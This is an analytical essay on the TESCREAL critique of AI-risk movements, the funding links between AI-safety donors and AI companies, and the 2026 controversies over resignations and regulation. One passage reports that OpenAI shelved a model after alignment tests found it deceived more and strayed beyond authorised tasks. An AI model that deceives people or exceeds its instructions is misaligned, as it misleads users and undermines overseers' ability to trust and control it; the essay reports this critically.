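The hardest test of the TESCREAL label is the dispute, among people it groups together, over whether to build AGI at all. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and the best-known accelerationist, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cause deaths and amounted to a form of murder. Torres argued that same year that the two camps want the same future and disagree only about how likely AGI is to kill everyone before they reach it.

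Andreessen seemed to agree that he belonged, since his Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList", according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, though this may have been a joke at the critics' expense. In his manifesto, he lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names used by a campaign to demoralise society. The one prominent man who publicly adopted the label therefore rejects the idea around which longtermists built their movement.

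Brennan is surprisingly generous to Torres, noting that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. An outsider in Silicon Valley would be struck by how much the two sides agree on, just as a medieval peasant would be on meeting a Republican and a Democrat who both believed in elections. The term "TESCREAL" helps that outsider understand the argument, but not guess which side a given person takes.

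Torres developed the claim of a family resemblance further in 2025, after Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that calls for a worldwide halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Torres's review of the book in Truthdig, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, argues that the two men want to postpone superintelligence rather than prevent it. A 2024 report from the institute that Soares directs takes that position, stating that it would be tragic never to build such systems but that humanity should first learn how to build them safely.

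The review relies on a distinction between terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, and final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman successors. Torres thinks Yudkowsky cares only about the final kind, and quotes him telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he doesn't mind being replaced by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." On another occasion Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike minds that cared for one another, though he added that we don't face that choice. Torres calls this outlook "digital eugenics" and concludes that our species disappears whether or not the machine obeys its makers.

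The quotations show that Yudkowsky's hopes differ from those of most people who might sign his petition, and some of them would want to know that. But Torres's conclusion treats two very different events as one. A hostile machine that killed everybody would kill 8 billion people against their will, whereas our species could also end without any killing if people slowly chose to become something else, or to have children who are something else. Someone who intensely dislikes the second future can still see why Yudkowsky fears only the first.

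In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) has since applied the same charge to the industry's leaders, placing Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among those who see the replacement of humans by digital posthumans as progress. Thiel had hesitated at length that summer when a New York Times columnist asked him whether he wanted the human race to endure.

Torres's review reaches a policy conclusion close to that of the book it attacks. Torres thinks that superintelligence is nowhere near, but agrees that an uncontrollable one would probably kill everyone, doubts that anyone could control one for long, and calls for a permanent ban. Yudkowsky agrees with Andreessen, against Torres, that posthumans should inherit the universe. But Yudkowsky and Torres both oppose letting a laboratory build a superintelligence, which Andreessen supports, and governments have to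 decide that question much sooner. Yudkowsky and Torres differ over enforcement. Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, and Torres condemns him for risking nuclear war. Brennan defends Yudkowsky on this point, arguing that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and can't see how anyone would enforce the moratorium that Torres supports without some threat of force. Torres's review, published after Brennan's defence, does not explain how that could be done.

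### Prévost and the bundle

Prévost's three currents, transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, are among the seven movements of the TESCREAL bundle. Lux Éditeur's summary of his book for foreign buyers mentions neither the acronym nor eugenics, and it does not use the argument about unscoped systems. But Gebru calls the bundle a "secular religion", speaks of saviours and describes utopia and apocalypse as two sides of the same coin, and Prévost similarly writes of prophets with a machine that will save or annihilate us. Like Gebru and Torres, he also puts doomers and builders under one name.

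Prévost gives capitalism a larger role than the First Monday paper does, although Gebru remarks that this religion suits billionaires because it never asks them to give their money to the people they exploit. Torres has since moved toward Prévost's view. The article on tech capitalists appeared in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, and *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Midlane, 2025) is an interview with Torres for Tribune, Jacobin's British counterpart.

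Prévost holds that AI cannot end the world, whereas Torres, one of the two originators of the TESCREAL thesis, thinks that a superintelligence almost certainly would if anyone built one. A reader who uses the thesis to support Prévost's book therefore has to leave out Torres's view of the danger.

Gebru and Torres also disagree with Prévost about what drives the race to build AGI. They argue that people who already longed for a posthuman future set out to build it, and the companies followed. Prévost starts with the companies' interests, and argues that talk of the apocalypse helps them sell their products and protect their power. Both accounts can be true, of different people or of the same person at different times. But exposing the profits will not stop the race if belief drives it, and tracing the ideas back to eugenics will not stop it if the motive is profit.

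## The money, the institutions and who gains from fear of AI

Much of the early funding for work on AI risk came from a few technology fortunes, and several of the donors also owned shares in AI companies. Lux Éditeur's summary of Prévost's book names none of them and mentions only "techno-oligarchs". The public record is more specific, because Open Philanthropy published its grants, recipients announced many gifts, and FTX's bankruptcy produced court filings.

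| Who paid | For what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, IT entrepreneur | A small part of his 2005 gift to Oxford, over £70 million in all, started Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute | The institute closed on 16 April 2024 |
| Elon Musk | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, for AI safety research | The institute now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Musk runs an AI company |
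| Open Philanthropy | About $14 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 to 2020 | The institute, where Yudkowsky works, now campaigns for a worldwide halt |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million to OpenAI over three years, from 2017 | Its director sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper to the Future of Life Institute in 2021 | The gift made the institute one of the richest groups in the field |
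| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | Led Anthropic's first investment round, $124 million, in 2021 | He signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause |
| FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange | $500 million for a stake in Anthropic in 2022 | The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it made the OpenAI grant, it said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in it, and Karnofsky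 took a job there in 2025.

So some of the people who paid for warnings about AI also stood to profit from selling it. This supports Prévost's suspicion better than the prophets' diplomas or tone of voice do. But the seat on the board didn't give the movement control of OpenAI. In November 2023 the company's directors, including Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

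In 2012, MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn a fortune and give it away. He later advised the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. The fund committed about $160 million in 2022 before FTX went bankrupt that November. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and money laundering on 2 November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The New Statesman (2023) reports that MacAskill said the fraud went against effective altruism's emphasis on integrity, but admitted he had not heeded concerns that people could misuse his moral ideas.

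The next fortune may be much larger, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" and expects the sale to send "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that she doesn't identify with the term, but all seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At September's valuation of $965 billion, 1 per cent of the company is worth $9.65 billion, more than seven times what creditors got for FTX's whole stake. If much of the donated money goes to AI safety, the field's biggest donors will have made their money from an AI company's shares, and Williams's complaint that the movement is too close to the industry will be hard to answer.

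### How grants build a field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how money and conviction turn AI safety into a profession. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the same issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined four areas in which the AI safety community forms and works: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

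Ahmed and colleagues argue that community-building and research reinforce each other, and that members of the community carry their shared assumptions into companies, universities and government. For example, a student might read about AI risk on a forum, get free career advice, and win a fellowship to write a forecast. Others on the forum then cite the forecast, and a donor reads it before deciding on the next round of fellowships. All of these people may be honest, but they may also have learned the subject from the same few texts, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

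The study is qualitative and has no comparison group. It describes how the field reproduces itself, but many fields would look similar under the same treatment. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations that included MacArthur and Ford, which is no reason to dismiss its research. Prizes can also pay for dissent. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would move its own estimate of the danger far enough, up or down. FTX collapsed before the fund could pay, and Open Philanthropy ran a similar but smaller contest the next year.

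In Washington, the money went to people close to the drafting of laws. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), which reproduces reporting by Politico, describes a "sprawling web" of influence. Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon fellowships, which place AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and gave tens of millions of dollars to researchers at think tanks such as RAND and Georgetown's CSET. Fellows may give honest advice, but a congressional office with no budget for an AI specialist will usually accept a free one, and charities concerned about welfare algorithms had no programme of that size.

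### Which came first

The magazine New Humanist credits the billions of Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried with helping longtermist ideas gain ground in universities. The money could have changed people's minds or paid to hire those who already agreed, and the dates mostly support the second explanation. According to Ough's admiring history, *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom was writing about existential risk and machine intelligence as early as 2001, four years before Martin's gift. In its first years, the Oxford institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with European Union money. It turned to AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning began to improve. Musk publicly praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before becoming a donor.

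Karnofsky is an even clearer example of a donor whom the argument persuaded. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and advised against giving it money. He changed his mind over the next few years, and the large grants came afterwards.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a rough test of whether money created the fear of AI. The field lost one of its largest sources of funding, yet within six months AI risk was getting more attention than ever. The release of ChatGPT explains the timing better than any grant does. The test is imperfect because Open Philanthropy kept funding the field, and people trained with earlier grants were ready when journalists called. The fear doesn't seem to have come from the funding, but the number of people who could work on it full time did depend on it, and a similar sum would have done as much for the study of biased algorithms. Broi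 (2026), in *Effective Altruism*, is right to credit the movement with a "real capacity" to steer funds and research agendas. The size of the field is therefore poor evidence that its fears are correct.

Donors could not always protect the institutions they funded. In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised Bostrom's institute up to £13.4 million, but two years later Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from raising funds or hiring. When it closed, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds".

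This research gave the companies a training method, which was more useful to them than publicity. Ough reports that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who both spent time at the Oxford institute, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. It began as safety research and helped to turn text predictors into assistants that millions of people would pay for. A critic could start with this example to show that the industry gained from AI safety, without guessing at anybody's motives.

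### September 2026

Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X on the night of 8 to 9 September. He had previously worked for OpenAI, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Baba Aissa's *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA* (2026) reports that the posts drew tens of millions of views within hours. According to Le Recul's *Démission chez Anthropic* (2026), Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon 83 minutes after he posted and gave his own estimate of the risk.

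In his column, Prévost blames the press for a panic that delighted the industry. He puts "lanceur d'alerte" (whistleblower) in quotation marks and calls Coxon's warning an apocalyptic prophecy.

Some journalists covered the warning better than Prévost allows. On 18 September Morgane Tual argued in Le Monde that the existential threat was still theoretical but that some of the worries were legitimate. Her colleague Szadkowski recommended the article on his blog, in *Démystifier (les logiciels qui tournent avec) l'IA* (2026), for balancing the two fairly. The article came out after the week Prévost was writing about, so he may still be right about the first rush of stories, but it shows that a newsroom could report the warning without endorsing it or treating it as advertising.

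Others went further than Prévost. Atlantico's *Operation IApocalypse* (2026), an opinion piece, says the spread of Coxon's posts was orchestrated. If somebody did organise it, campaigners who want AI stopped had at least as strong a motive as the companies. NVO's *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), in the magazine of the CGT trade union, claims that research has tirelessly refuted the fear of extinction. Researchers, including Thorstad, have found weak points in many of the arguments behind that fear, but nobody has refuted it.

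Le Recul found Anthropic saying as little as possible while it prepared its share sale. This silence is only weak evidence that the company didn't welcome the free publicity, because American rules restrict what a company may say before it sells shares. Its prospectus contains nearly a hundred pages of risk factors, some of them about advanced AI, according to TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, an article on effective altruism in Silicon Valley. Lawyers write such pages to protect the company from investor lawsuits, and few readers would take them for advertising.

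Two events that autumn fit Prévost's account less well. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A company that wants to look all-powerful might boast that a model is too clever to release, but customers don't want an assistant that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also gave up sales, but only until it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

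On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Safety researchers are scarce, and employing them lets a laboratory claim to be the responsible one. If they followed Bengio's advice, the companies would lose both their work and that claim, so the advice is unlikely to please the industry.

### What fear buys

The three gains that Benoit attributes to the companies, in investment, regulation and public attention, can be checked separately.

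Companies can raise money for AI without fear of it, though fear may help. In 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed fears of an AI takeover for a decade. Both companies spent enormous sums on AI, and their shareholders let them. Fear probably helps Anthropic more, which sells itself as the careful company.

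People can also profit from denying the danger. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told Le Monde in February 2026 that the warnings from Altman and Dario Amodei were "mostly distraction tactics". Prévost makes a similar argument, but Mensch competes with both men. If commercial interest is a reason to doubt their warnings, it is equally a reason to doubt his dismissal of them.

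The companies' record on regulation is mixed. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, a requirement that an established company could meet more easily than a new one. A year later OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch a political fund with more than $100 million to fight strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side in early 2026. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fear to get rules that would hurt its rivals. The charge is plausible for Anthropic, and for OpenAI in 2023, but it can't explain why so much of the industry spent money to defeat the rules it was supposedly using fear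 to get.

The claim about attention is the easiest to test, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe and others headlines about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about bias or misinformation, and people remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is evidence against the claim as it applies to public opinion, but legislators with limited time and foundations with limited money may still have to choose between the two concerns.

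### Sincere and still useful

Prévost can answer much of this by dropping any claim about motives. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists supported laws against Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them because they sold liquor on Sundays. The Baptists' sincerity didn't stop the bootleggers from making money. In the same way, Coxon could mean every word and still leave readers with the impression that Anthropic makes the most powerful machine in the world.

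Andreessen used the same comparison in 2023, casting people who warn about AI as Baptists and executives who want regulation as bootleggers. He concluded that governments should leave AI developers alone, the opposite of what Prévost wants. The comparison shows who may profit from a law, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether the law is good.

It also fits some warnings better than others. When an executive says that AI is dangerous and that his company should therefore build it first, the warning is also a sales pitch. When Bengio tells staff to leave, or Yudkowsky asks governments to shut the laboratories, a company can profit only if the public remembers the danger but forgets what they asked for. Newspapers can make that more likely by printing the probability of extinction in the headline and leaving out what the speaker wants done about it. Prévost's charge of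 journalistic failure is fair for such coverage, and a reporter could fix this by asking Coxon what he wants done and Anthropic why it won't do it.
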